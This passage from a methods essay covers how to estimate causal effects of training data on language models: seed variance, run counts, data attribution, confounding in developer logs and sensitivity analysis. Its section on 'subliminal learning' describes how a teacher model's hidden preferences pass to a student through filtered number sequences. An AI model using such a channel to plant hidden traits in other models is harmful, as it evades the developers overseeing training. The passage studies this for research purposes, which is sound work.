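The paired effect of −0.162 has a p-value of 0.001, and the unpaired effect of −0.064 has a p-value of 0.132. The unpaired p-value fell to 0.053 when Sellam and colleagues resampled only the occupations, and to 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds. A researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations would therefore have concluded that starting early had a clear benefit. The paper gives no intervals for these two effects, but under a normal approximation the p-values correspond to 95% intervals of very roughly −0.26 to −0.06 for the paired effect and −0.18 to +0.05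 for the unpaired one.

An appendix estimates that the new models score 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher than the original BERT on the reading-comprehension test (95% confidence interval). Because only one original BERT exists, the calculation treats its score as fixed, so the result compares a training procedure with one particular model.

The method's guarantee applies to large numbers of seeds and test items. In the same appendix, Sellam and colleagues compared two million training steps with one million using five paired seeds, and found a gain of 0.7 points on a standard language-understanding task with p < 0.001. That p-value looks too small for five pairs. If the extra training had no effect, all five differences would still favour two million steps one time in 32, so a test based only on their signs could not give a p-value below 0.03. Resampling five values also understates the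 variance of their mean by a fifth on average.

### How much newer models vary between seeds

BERT is small and old, but later work has found similar variation in models that generate text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on standard tests was mostly steady across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree, settled at about 0.5.

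Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in the training loss and unusual accuracy. If one run in five goes wrong in this way, an arm of only three runs has about a 49% chance of containing at least one bad run, and a single bad run can produce a large difference between arms that the treatment did not cause.

Larger models can still vary between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, even when the data order was the same and only the initial weights changed, though accuracy on HellaSwag, a common benchmark, was relatively stable. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' next-token probabilities across seeds. They found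 that larger models become more alike again late in training, and do so faster than smaller ones, while the smallest never do. The variation therefore depends on the outcome measured as well as on model size, so a developer needs to estimate it for the behaviour in question.

As with the CIFAR-10 classifier, fixing one source of randomness did little to reduce the variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, so the differences between them mean little, but fixing one source clearly did not halve the spread.

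Fine-tuned models also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on the same data. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but by different amounts depending on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks building new datasets to improve its accuracy before checking how much scores varied between seeds. When they trained one configuration three times with different seeds, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every single-run difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the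 best and worst seeds. Three runs give only a loose estimate of the spread, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even a standard deviation of 2.3 points would cast doubt on most of the differences.

The low run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Much of its apparent loss of ability may therefore have been a failure to follow the format. A score that mixes ability and formatting will vary more between runs than a measure of either alone, so a developer can sometimes use far fewer runs by choosing a measure that separates them.

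### How many runs an experiment needs

A power calculation turns the spread between seeds into a number of runs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, and Δ the smallest effect that the developer wants to be able to detect. With two independent arms, the number of runs per arm is approximately

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / Δ²,

where z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ. Suppose that the rate of flattering answers has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and the honesty data lowers it by 2. Then n = 2 × 7.85 × 9 / 4 = 35.3, so the developer needs 36 runs per arm, or 72 in total. Because Δ enters as a square, an effect of 1 point would need 142 per arm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did the same calculation for their own results at 90% power and arrived at about 11 seeds per arm for their largest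 effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed when the outcomes of the two runs in a pair tend to be high or low together. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, the difference within a pair has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of pairs needed is the earlier figure multiplied by 1 − ρ.

| Correlation within pairs | Pairs needed | Total runs |
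|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 8 |

The normal approximation underestimates the number of pairs needed towards the bottom of the table. A t-test, which accounts for estimating the spread from the same few pairs, needs about ten pairs at a correlation of 0.8 and six at 0.9.

The correlation between paired runs is hard to know in advance. It should be high when both runs branch from the same checkpoint shortly before the end, as in the BERT experiment, because both inherit that checkpoint's peculiarities. Two runs that share a seed from the first step may soon have little in common. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the treatment was brief training on an artificial language before the ordinary text, in a model with 3 billion weights. Across three seeds, the untreated models averaged 54.3, 54.0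 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks, and the treatment added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The gain varied less than the baseline, which is encouraging. But on a grammar test, the effect in the same pairs ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even its sign was unclear. Three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation for either outcome.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-2 on text altered to strengthen or weaken its preference for certain sentence patterns. Over five seeds, the strengthening version moved the preference score by 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while a control version moved it by 0.03. The strengthening effect was about ten times the standard deviation between seeds, so a power calculation was hardly necessary.

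Few developers can afford 72 pretraining runs of a large model, so many experiment on small models or test many treatments in a single run. Each approach requires a further assumption.

### One treated run and one untreated run

Developers often have only one model trained with the new data and one trained without it. With σ = 3 and no pairing, the difference between them has the standard deviation of 4.2 points worked out earlier, so a 95% interval extends 8.3 points either side of the estimate. A true effect of 2 points would reach statistical significance only about 8% of the time. When it did, the estimate would be more than four times too large in magnitude, and about one time in ten it would have the wrong sign. The developer also has to take σ from another experiment, because a single run per treatment can't show how much runs vary under the same treatment.

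Testing the two models on more questions does not show whether the treatment caused the difference between them. Sellam and colleagues took two of their untreated BERT models and trained 25 pronoun systems on each. The average bias score was 0.368 for one and 0.571 for the other, a difference of 0.203 with p = 0.009. This difference was real, but both models had received the same treatment, and it was larger than the 0.162 change from swapping pronouns. If one of the two had been the treated model, the same test would have produced an equally small p-value, and a careless reader would have attributed the difference to the data.

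One run per arm can support a claim about the two models. It can also support a claim about the treatment if the difference is far larger than any plausible spread between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found such a difference, although their accuracy scores were uninformative. The model reasoned in Greek in none of 1,000 test answers before fine-tuning and in about 98% afterwards. This held across all three seeds, while accuracy varied by almost eight points. If the effect is 2 points and the spread between seeds is 3, a developer with two runs has learned very little about the treatment and should report the result as inconclusive.

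### Randomising every example at once

So far, each experiment has tested one treatment. A developer may instead want to know which of many training examples or data sources caused a behaviour. Testing each one separately would take many experiments. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) randomise all the examples or sources together.

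Let U(S) be the score of interest for a model trained on a subset S of the data. The score could be the test accuracy or the probability of one particular answer. The average marginal effect (AME) of example n is

AME(n) = E[U(S with n) − U(S)],

where the mean is over random subsets S that do not contain n. To draw a subset, Lin and colleagues first pick an inclusion rate p at random from a fixed list, and then include each other example with probability p. This is an average treatment effect in which the unit is a run on a random subset and the treatment is the presence of example n. Each run serves as a treated unit for the examples it includes and as an untreated unit for all the rest.

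The average marginal effect (AME) averages over subsets of different sizes because a single example rarely matters in the full dataset. In one image experiment, the training data included 50 deliberately corrupted pictures that taught a model to give a wrong label. Removing up to half of the data at random did not change the wrong label, since enough corrupted pictures always remained. The effect of each picture showed up only in smaller subsets. An example can therefore have a large AME even if deleting it from the full training set would change nothing, so the AME is not a forecast of what deleting it would do.

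Varying p across runs creates a confounder. When p is high, example n is more likely to be in the subset, and so is every other example. Suppose p is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the score without n is 10 in the small subsets and 40 in the large ones, and n always adds 1 point. Runs that include n then average 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 35, while runs that exclude it average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. The raw difference is 19 points, even though n adds only 1.

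The cure is inverse probability weighting with a propensity score that the researcher knows exactly, because they chose it. Lin and colleagues give each run a variable X(n) for each example, equal to 1/p if the run includes n and −1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. At any given p, the mean of X(n)·U is

p × (1/p) × E[U | n in] − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) × E[U | n out] = E[U | n in] − E[U | n out],

which is the effect of n at that inclusion rate. Averaging over p gives the AME, and in the invented case it gives 1 point. Because the examples enter independently once p is fixed, the variables for different examples are uncorrelated, so a single linear regression of the score on all of them recovers every AME at the same time, up to a known constant.

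A regression with 50,000 unknown coefficients would normally need more than 50,000 runs. Lin and colleagues assume that only k of the N training examples have any effect, and use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most coefficients to zero. The number of runs needed then grows only in proportion to k log N. They also add dummy variables that had no influence on the training, and use the size of those variables' coefficients to judge which of the other coefficients reflect real effects.

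They planted the corruptions in their tests, so they knew which items were corrupted. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted items that the method flagged. The numbers of models follow from the paper's formula and settings.

| Test, training from scratch | Items randomised | Items corrupted | Models trained | Precision | Recall |
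|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image set | 4,960 | 10 | about 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Handwriting, grouped by writer | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 49,970 | 20 | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 50,000 | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |

The method rarely flags an example that isn't responsible, but on the larger image sets it misses almost half of those that are. Lin and colleagues raised recall on the last test to 87.1% by fine-tuning the finished model on each subset, which takes little enough compute to allow about 18,700 models. But this changes the treatment, because the finished model has already trained on every example, including those a given subset leaves out.

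Thousands of runs are feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models. The assumption that few examples matter also suits planted corruptions better than honesty data, where thousands of examples may each contribute a little. The design is more promising for a handful of data sources. A developer with ten sources could include each one in a run with probability one half. If the spread between runs is still 3 points after the regression accounts for the sources, the 72 runs needed to detect a 2-point effect of one source would detect effects of that size nearly as well for all ten. Each estimate would average a source's effect over different combinations of the other nine, so it could differ from the effect in the mix the developer actually uses.

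### Predicting the result without retraining

A datamodel uses the same kind of data to predict the score of a model trained on any subset S. The prediction is a constant plus one coefficient for each example in S. If every example is included in S with the same fixed probability, these coefficients are the AMEs at that inclusion rate. Fitting them by experiment also takes a great many runs, and influence functions are an attempt to compute similar coefficients from a single trained model.

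Influence functions replace the removal of an example with a very small reduction in its weight. For a training example z and a test query q, the estimated change in the loss on q from removing z is proportional to

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last term is the direction in which training on z pushes the weights. The matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts that push into a shift in the final weights. The first term gives the effect of that shift on the loss for q. As König and colleagues note, the formula is accurate for simple models such as linear regression. For a large network, it rests on assumptions that usually fail, such as that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. H is also so large that researchers have to approximate it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead derive influence functions from a theory of how the data shift the whole distribution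 of outcomes over runs, without assuming that the loss is a simple bowl shape. Their derivation justifies using influence functions better than the original did, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are in practice.

A more exact approach differentiates through the whole training process. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such gradient yields predictions for every possible subset at once, using about as much compute as the training run. Ilyas and Engstrom obtained their near-exact predictions this way. The result describes one run with a fixed seed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that the quantity the calculation carries backwards through every training step can grow too large for the computer to represent over a full run.

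Randomised retraining remains the standard for judging all these methods. The usual test is the linear datamodelling score, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) defines as the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes across models retrained on subsets of the data, averaged over queries. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on a random half of a small set of Wikipedia text. The score there is a rank correlation, so a method that predicted every effect at a tenth of its true size would still get a perfect score. A developer can use a high-scoring method to choose which data to test, but would need to retrain the model to learn how large the effect is.

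Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the right data in pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once including all sentences with a certain property and once excluding them. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly, and tested whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences among the ten most influential. The results depended heavily on the property. For one grammatical pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten were sentences of the right kind. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, although a simple keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one body of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

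Some of the apparent errors were reasonable, since many of the other highly ranked sentences had a related feature, and a model may well learn about "himself" partly from sentences like "the boy hurt his knee". The retraining results are also weaker than they look, because Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition, with the data in a different order each time. On the first body of text, the full model knew 52 facts that the filtered one didn't. But accuracy fell by only 3.7% of 601 facts, or about 22. If both numbers are based on the same criterion, the filtered model must have known about 30 facts that the full one didn't. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such reversals to the removal of competing answers, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain them, as well as some of the 52.

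The evidence is thinner still for larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Laura Ruis and others on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that support a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. This tests whether the documents look relevant, but only retraining could show whether removing them would have changed the answers.

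## How a developer's own choices break unconfoundedness

An analyst who cannot run new experiments may still have the developer's log of each past run's data, settings and test scores. But developers change a recipe because of how earlier models behaved, and whatever made those models behave badly may also affect the next one. Causal graphs show which comparisons this biases. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A back-door path connects the treatment to the outcome but starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. This path produces a correlation that isn't an effect of the treatment, unless the analyst blocks it, usually by adjusting for a variable on the path.

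### Fixing the checkpoints that look worst

A developer tests a checkpoint, sees bad behaviour and applies a fix, such as a round of corrective data:

fix ← test score ← underlying fault → later behaviour

The size of the error this causes in an analyst's estimate depends on how long the fault would have lasted without the fix. Suppose the fix has no effect, and the developer applies it to checkpoints that give flattering answers to 30% of test questions but not to those that do so for 10%. The table shows the rates of flattering answers on a later test and three common estimates of the fix's effect, in percentage points.

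| Without a fix, the gap would | Treated, later | Untreated, later | Difference in later rates | Change in the treated | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 30% | 10% | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Half disappear | 25% | 15% | +10 | −5 | −10 |
| Disappear | 20% | 20% | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The true effect is zero in every row. Comparing the later rates gives the right answer only if the gap was temporary, while comparing the changes in rates (difference-in-differences) gives the right answer only if the gap was permanent.

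Economists call the temporary case Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter's 1978 study of job training. People tend to sign up for training when their earnings have just fallen, and many would have recovered without it, so a before-and-after comparison includes that recovery in the programme's estimated effect. A checkpoint's score can also dip temporarily because of an unlucky set of test questions or some odd data late in training. One remedy, as Imbens and Xu (2024) explain in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, is to control for earlier earnings in the regression instead of subtracting them. Here, this means comparing treated and untreated checkpoints with the same test score. That would give the right answer in all three rows, but only if the developer had left some checkpoints at each score untreated.

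### Retuning, shared parents and discarded runs

Developers often change several things at once. An engineer who overhauls a recipe may add new data and also lower the learning rate:

new data ← decision to overhaul → learning rate → behaviour

If some runs in the log have the new data with the old learning rate, the analyst can adjust for the learning rate. If the two always changed together, the log contains nothing that could separate their effects. The graph is different if the engineer retuned the learning rate *because* the new data required it:

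new data → learning rate → behaviour

The learning rate is now a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the developer wants to estimate. Both graphs are consistent with the same log, so the analyst has to ask the engineer which one is correct.

Runs that start from the same checkpoint also share its faults:

treatment ← parent checkpoint → behaviour

Suppose eight of the ten runs from checkpoint A get the treatment, but only two of the ten from checkpoint B. If A's descendants have a rate 12 points higher than B's with or without the treatment, the raw comparison of treated and untreated runs overestimates the effect by 12 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 7.2 points. Comparing only runs with the same parent removes this bias, but that is impossible if the developer treated all of one parent's runs and none of the other's. The analyst also has to trace each run's ancestry, because a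 run logged as untreated may descend from a parent that already had the treatment.

Finally, developers keep the changes that seem to work and may delete the records of the rest:

treatment → test result ← luck, and test result → kept in the log

Suppose a developer tests many changes that do nothing, using one run with each change and one without, and rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. About half of the changes will seem to help. If the developer logs only those, the average improvement in the log will be 3.4 points. Adjusting for other variables can't correct this bias, because it comes from the missing runs. The test result is a collider, a common effect of two variables, and selecting on it or on its consequences links the treatment to luck. Companies that publish only their best models create the same bias in public data.

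### When the developer responds more than once

Training a model often involves several rounds of testing and fixing, and each fix changes the score that determines the next:

first fix → midpoint score → second fix → final behaviour

midpoint score ← underlying fault → final behaviour

*Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* describes the same loop in HIV care. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral drugs only once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold. The drugs then raised the count, which influenced later treatment decisions.

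The analyst needs to adjust for the midpoint score because it is a confounder for the second fix, but the score is also a result of the first fix. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment then fails. Holding the score fixed blocks part of the first fix's effect, and can open a new path, here between the first fix and the underlying fault.

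Wager uses an invented trial of 32,000 patients, adapted from a textbook by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, to show the size of the problem. In the first round, each patient has a 50% chance of getting the drug. In the second round, the chance is 40% for patients with a normal CD4 count and 80% for those with a low count.

| Drug in first round | CD4 count afterwards | Patients | Mean final health score |
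|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | 4,000 | 84 |
| No | Low | 12,000 | 52 |
| Yes | Normal | 8,000 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | 8,000 | 44 |

The drug has no effect on the health score. Both first-round groups average 60, and within each row the second dose makes no difference. Yet patients who got the drug twice average 54.7 and those who never got it average 68, an apparent effect of −13.3. Comparing patients with the same CD4 count still gives an apparent effect of −8.

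The −8 arises because the drug raises the CD4 count of some patients without improving their final health. The table fits a population in which a quarter of patients always have a normal count and score 84, a quarter have a normal count only with the drug and score 68, and half always have a low count and score 44. Treatment adds the middle group to the patients with normal counts, which lowers the average score among them from 84 to 76. Similarly, a fix might teach a model to do well on the midpoint test without changing how it behaves later. Comparing models with equal midpoint scores would then mean comparing untreated models that are good with treated models that only do well on the test.

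Robins began to develop methods for this problem in the 1980s. They rely on sequential unconfoundedness, which requires that in each round, the treatment is as good as random given everything recorded so far. The analyst can then weight each unit by

1 / [P(first treatment | history) × P(second treatment | history)],

where each probability is for the treatment that the unit actually received. A patient who got the drug twice has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 if their count was normal and 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if it was low. The 3,200 patients of the first kind and 6,400 of the second then represent 16,000 each, with an average score of (76 + 44)/2 = 60. The same calculation for patients who never got the drug also gives 60, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. Another of Robins's methods, g-computation, models how each unit would have developed under a given sequence of treatments.

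These methods need a lot of data. If each of five rounds has an even chance of including the fix, only one run in 32 includes it in all five, so a log of 100 runs would contain about three such runs.

### Traits that the log does not record

An analyst can adjust only for what the log contains, and training data can have properties that nobody thought to record. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then take a "student" that starts from the same base model and fine-tune it on the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats. The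 student may then name the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student's chance of answering "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The student had trained with the model's standard opening instructions, and when the researchers removed them for the test, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect also depended much more on the random seed used to generate the numbers than on the seed used for training. Two datasets from the same teacher can therefore have quite different effects, even if their log entries are identical.

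Training settings can make an even bigger difference. Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they updated all its weights and 87% of the time when they used the smallest adapter. They report each set-up at the learning rate that produced the strongest effect, so 87% is not typical. They also found that the effect is not specific to LoRA, because a large adapter that had barely picked up the preference picked it up strongly once they added a standard penalty on large weights or more varied data. An analyst who ignored such settings could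 conclude that the dataset was harmless or powerful, depending on which runs were in the log.

The effect depends heavily on whether teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two families of open models. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2% after.

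In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects in small models. They matched each student with a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference, then counted the students that had a stronger preference than every control.

| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
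|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but transfer through numbers is much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the students for so long that they became worse at modelling language. The pattern may not hold for other ways of training on a teacher. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model.

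Skills can also pass between models in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A control student, trained with the same 11,000 questions, settings and seed but on the base model's answers, did not improve. A Nemotron student, which had a different base from the teacher's, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

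For an analyst, the danger is that hidden traits vary together with the treatment. Suppose a developer begins to use honesty data in March, and in the same month switches to a newer model to write the ordinary conversations:

treatment ← date of run → model that wrote the conversations → hidden trait → behaviour

The estimated effect of the honesty data then includes the effect of whatever trait the conversations carry. If the trait is in the honesty data itself, it is part of the treatment. Many developers use their own models to write training data, and those models may share a base with the model being trained. Transfer is strongest in that case. An analyst could adjust for much of this confounding if the developer recorded which model wrote each dataset and that model's ancestry.

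The hidden property is sometimes measurable. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences that matched the teacher's answers only in how often each number appeared. Training on these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An analyst could therefore detect some of what the data carried by checking number frequencies, but only if they already suspected that the frequencies mattered.

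### No untreated checkpoints to compare with

Even a complete log is little help if the developer fixed every badly behaved checkpoint. Suppose the developer applies the fix whenever the test score is above 25%. Untreated checkpoints that scored 10% and 20% later have rates of 12% and 18%. Treated ones that scored 30% later have a rate of 22%. The analyst needs to know what the treated checkpoints would have done without the fix, and has to extrapolate:

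| Assumption about high scores | Rate without the fix | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues in a straight line | 24% | −2 points |
| High scores are mostly bad luck | 20% | +2 points |
| Serious faults persist in full | 30% | −8 points |

All three assumptions fit the untreated checkpoints equally well. A linear regression assumes the straight line, so it would give an estimate of −2, possibly with a narrow confidence interval.

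The usual remedy is trimming, which drops treated units that have no comparable untreated ones. But if the developer fixes every bad checkpoint, trimming would drop every treated checkpoint. The analyst could still compare checkpoints just above and just below the 25% cut-off, but this gives the effect only for borderline cases, and the developer probably cares more about the worst ones.

König and colleagues note that adjusting for covariates makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no covariates define 1,024 groups, far more than the number of large training runs most developers have.

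### LaLonde's test

LaLonde's 1986 study is the best-known test of whether adjustment works when people choose their own treatment. He used data from the National Supported Work programme, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training. The programme had assigned people at random, which gave him a reliable estimate of the effect. Among men, training raised 1978 earnings by $886, according to LaLonde's results, which Imbens and Xu reproduce. He then replaced the randomised control group with men from two national surveys, the PSID and the CPS, and used the standard economic methods of the time to re-estimate the effect.

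| Method | Randomised controls | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusted for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjusted for 1975 earnings | $897 | −$2,380 | −$1,543 |
| Adjusted for all recorded covariates | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

The choice of method hardly matters with randomised controls, but it changes the sign of the estimate with the surveys. Men in the PSID had earned about $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees, so the regressions had to extrapolate a long way. LaLonde also found that standard tests of model fit gave little guidance on which estimate to believe.

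Dehejia and Wahba replied in 1999 with a subset of the men for whom they also had 1974 earnings. It included 185 of LaLonde's 297 trainees and had an experimental estimate of $1,794. They used propensity scores to find survey members who resembled the trainees, discarded the rest and obtained estimates close to the benchmark. But their success depended partly on the subset. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) lists experimental benchmarks of $886, $1,794 and $2,748 for three samples from the same programme, so the benchmark itself varies greatly with who is in the sample.

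Imbens and Xu applied ten estimators, most of them modern, to Dehejia and Wahba's data. With CPS controls and good overlap, the estimates clustered around the experimental benchmark. With PSID controls and good overlap, the estimates also agreed with one another, but all were negative, while the benchmark was +$306. The estimates were uncertain enough that this gap could be due to chance. With LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the estimates were negative and missed the benchmark.

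Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, estimating the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before it began. Every estimator gave a large negative effect, even with CPS controls and good overlap. Unconfoundedness therefore looks doubtful in the same data that produced accurate estimates. Agreement between ten estimators shows that they adjust successfully for the same covariates, but it isn't evidence that those covariates are sufficient.

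Developers' logs may do better on this test than job-training records. Imbens and Xu give an example that passes, a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that includes six years of earnings from before they won. A developer can often score many earlier checkpoints from the same run, which gives the analyst a similar history to adjust for and to use in placebo tests.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

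A sensitivity analysis doesn't assume that unconfoundedness holds. It asks how much the answer would change if it failed by a given amount. Suppose an analyst has adjusted for everything in the log and estimates that a treatment lowers the rate of flattering answers by 6 points. Some hidden yes-or-no property of the runs might change the rate by δ points, whether or not a run is treated. If a share p₁ of treated runs and a share p₀ of comparable untreated runs have it, then

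bias = δ × (p₁ − p₀).

If the property lowers the rate by 10 points and is present in 50% of treated runs and 10% of untreated ones, the bias is −4 points and the true effect is −2. To explain the whole estimate of −6, a property that lowers the rate by 12 points would need a gap of 50 percentage points between the groups, and one that lowers it by 8 would need a gap of 75. A property that lowers the rate by less than 6 points couldn't explain the whole estimate alone, because the gap can't exceed 100.

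The analysis can therefore support a conclusion when the estimate is large and there are good reasons, from outside the calculation, to think that any hidden confounder is weak. Analysts commonly leave out an important measured covariate, such as the parent checkpoint, see how far the estimate moves, and ask whether a hidden confounder could plausibly matter more. Subliminal learning is a reason for caution, since data that looks like random numbers has moved a preference by tens of points. The difference p₁ − p₀ is easier to limit, for example by checking that the same model wrote the ordinary conversations for both groups.

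When the possible bias is large, a sensitivity analysis that allows for all of it gives a range too wide to be useful. LaLonde's raw PSID comparison was wrong by about $16,500. An analyst who allowed for that much bias in either direction would have concluded that the programme's effect on earnings was somewhere between a loss of about $32,000 and a gain of about $900. Missing overlap also leaves a wide range. The treated checkpoints that ended at 22% could, in principle, have had any rate from 0% to 100% without the fix, so the effect lies somewhere between −78 and +22 points. Only outside knowledge about how such checkpoints behave can narrow that range.

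### What if the developer writes down the rule?

There is a good argument that this is too pessimistic about AI developers. LaLonde could not know why each person enrolled. *Unconfoundedness* accepts that outsiders can never fully understand people's motives, and requires only that researchers understand the assignment mechanism well enough. But developers themselves decide which checkpoints go through a fine-tuning round, and they can record exactly how they decided.

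Suppose the rule is to apply the fix when the test score is above 25%, and nobody departs from it:

underlying faults → test score → fix

The only arrow into the fix comes from the test score, so adjusting for the score blocks every back-door path, however many hidden faults influence it. Unconfoundedness holds by design, even though the developer applies the fix in response to bad behaviour. If the developer tests and fixes the model repeatedly, sequential unconfoundedness also holds, provided the rule for applying fixes uses only recorded information. Very few social scientists know the rule that assigned treatment in their data.

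The argument is correct, but a strict cut-off still leaves no overlap. The developer could instead run a small randomised experiment within its ordinary work, applying the fix with a probability of 90% above the cut-off and 10% below it. The analyst would then know every propensity score exactly, and Wager proves that weighting by known probabilities gives an unbiased estimate. Traits hidden in the other data would not bias it either, if the developer chose that data without regard to the random draw. If 50 checkpoints score above the cut-off, about five would go without the fix, and the developer may have to fix them later. With a standard deviation of 3 points between otherwise similar runs, the standard error of the effect for these 50 checkpoints would be about 1.4 points, compared with 0.85 for an even split.

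Without that randomness, a written rule helps only if it covers everything that influenced the decision. An engineer adds a causal arrow that the rule omits by reading some transcripts and skipping the fix for a model that seems fine, or by lowering the learning rate only for the runs that get the fix. The developer would have to log such exceptions, the reasons for them, and the runs that were later abandoned. Developers can reconstruct few of these details from memory months later, so the argument is much stronger for logs they start keeping now than for existing ones.

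## Comparing released models from different developers

Researchers outside a company can study the models that companies and universities have released, using whatever the developers disclosed about them, but they can't see the company's rule for choosing treatments or its log. König and colleagues call the use of released models the observational approach. It costs almost nothing, because other people have already paid for the training. But developers often keep even the number of weights in a model secret, and those who release the weights often don't disclose the mix of training data. Researchers can therefore adjust for only a few covariates, even though each developer chose its training recipe for its own, mostly unpublished, reasons.

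### How fast do training methods improve?

Newer language models are better partly because developers train them with more computing power and data, and partly because training methods have improved. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using 231 models. For each model they recorded the year, the number of weights, the size of the training dataset and the loss (prediction error) on standard texts. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

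Their method treats better algorithms as if they were extra data and extra weights. A model trained on D tokens in year Y performs like a model from a reference year Y₀ trained on a larger, "effective" dataset:

D_eff = D · exp(g(Y − Y₀)).

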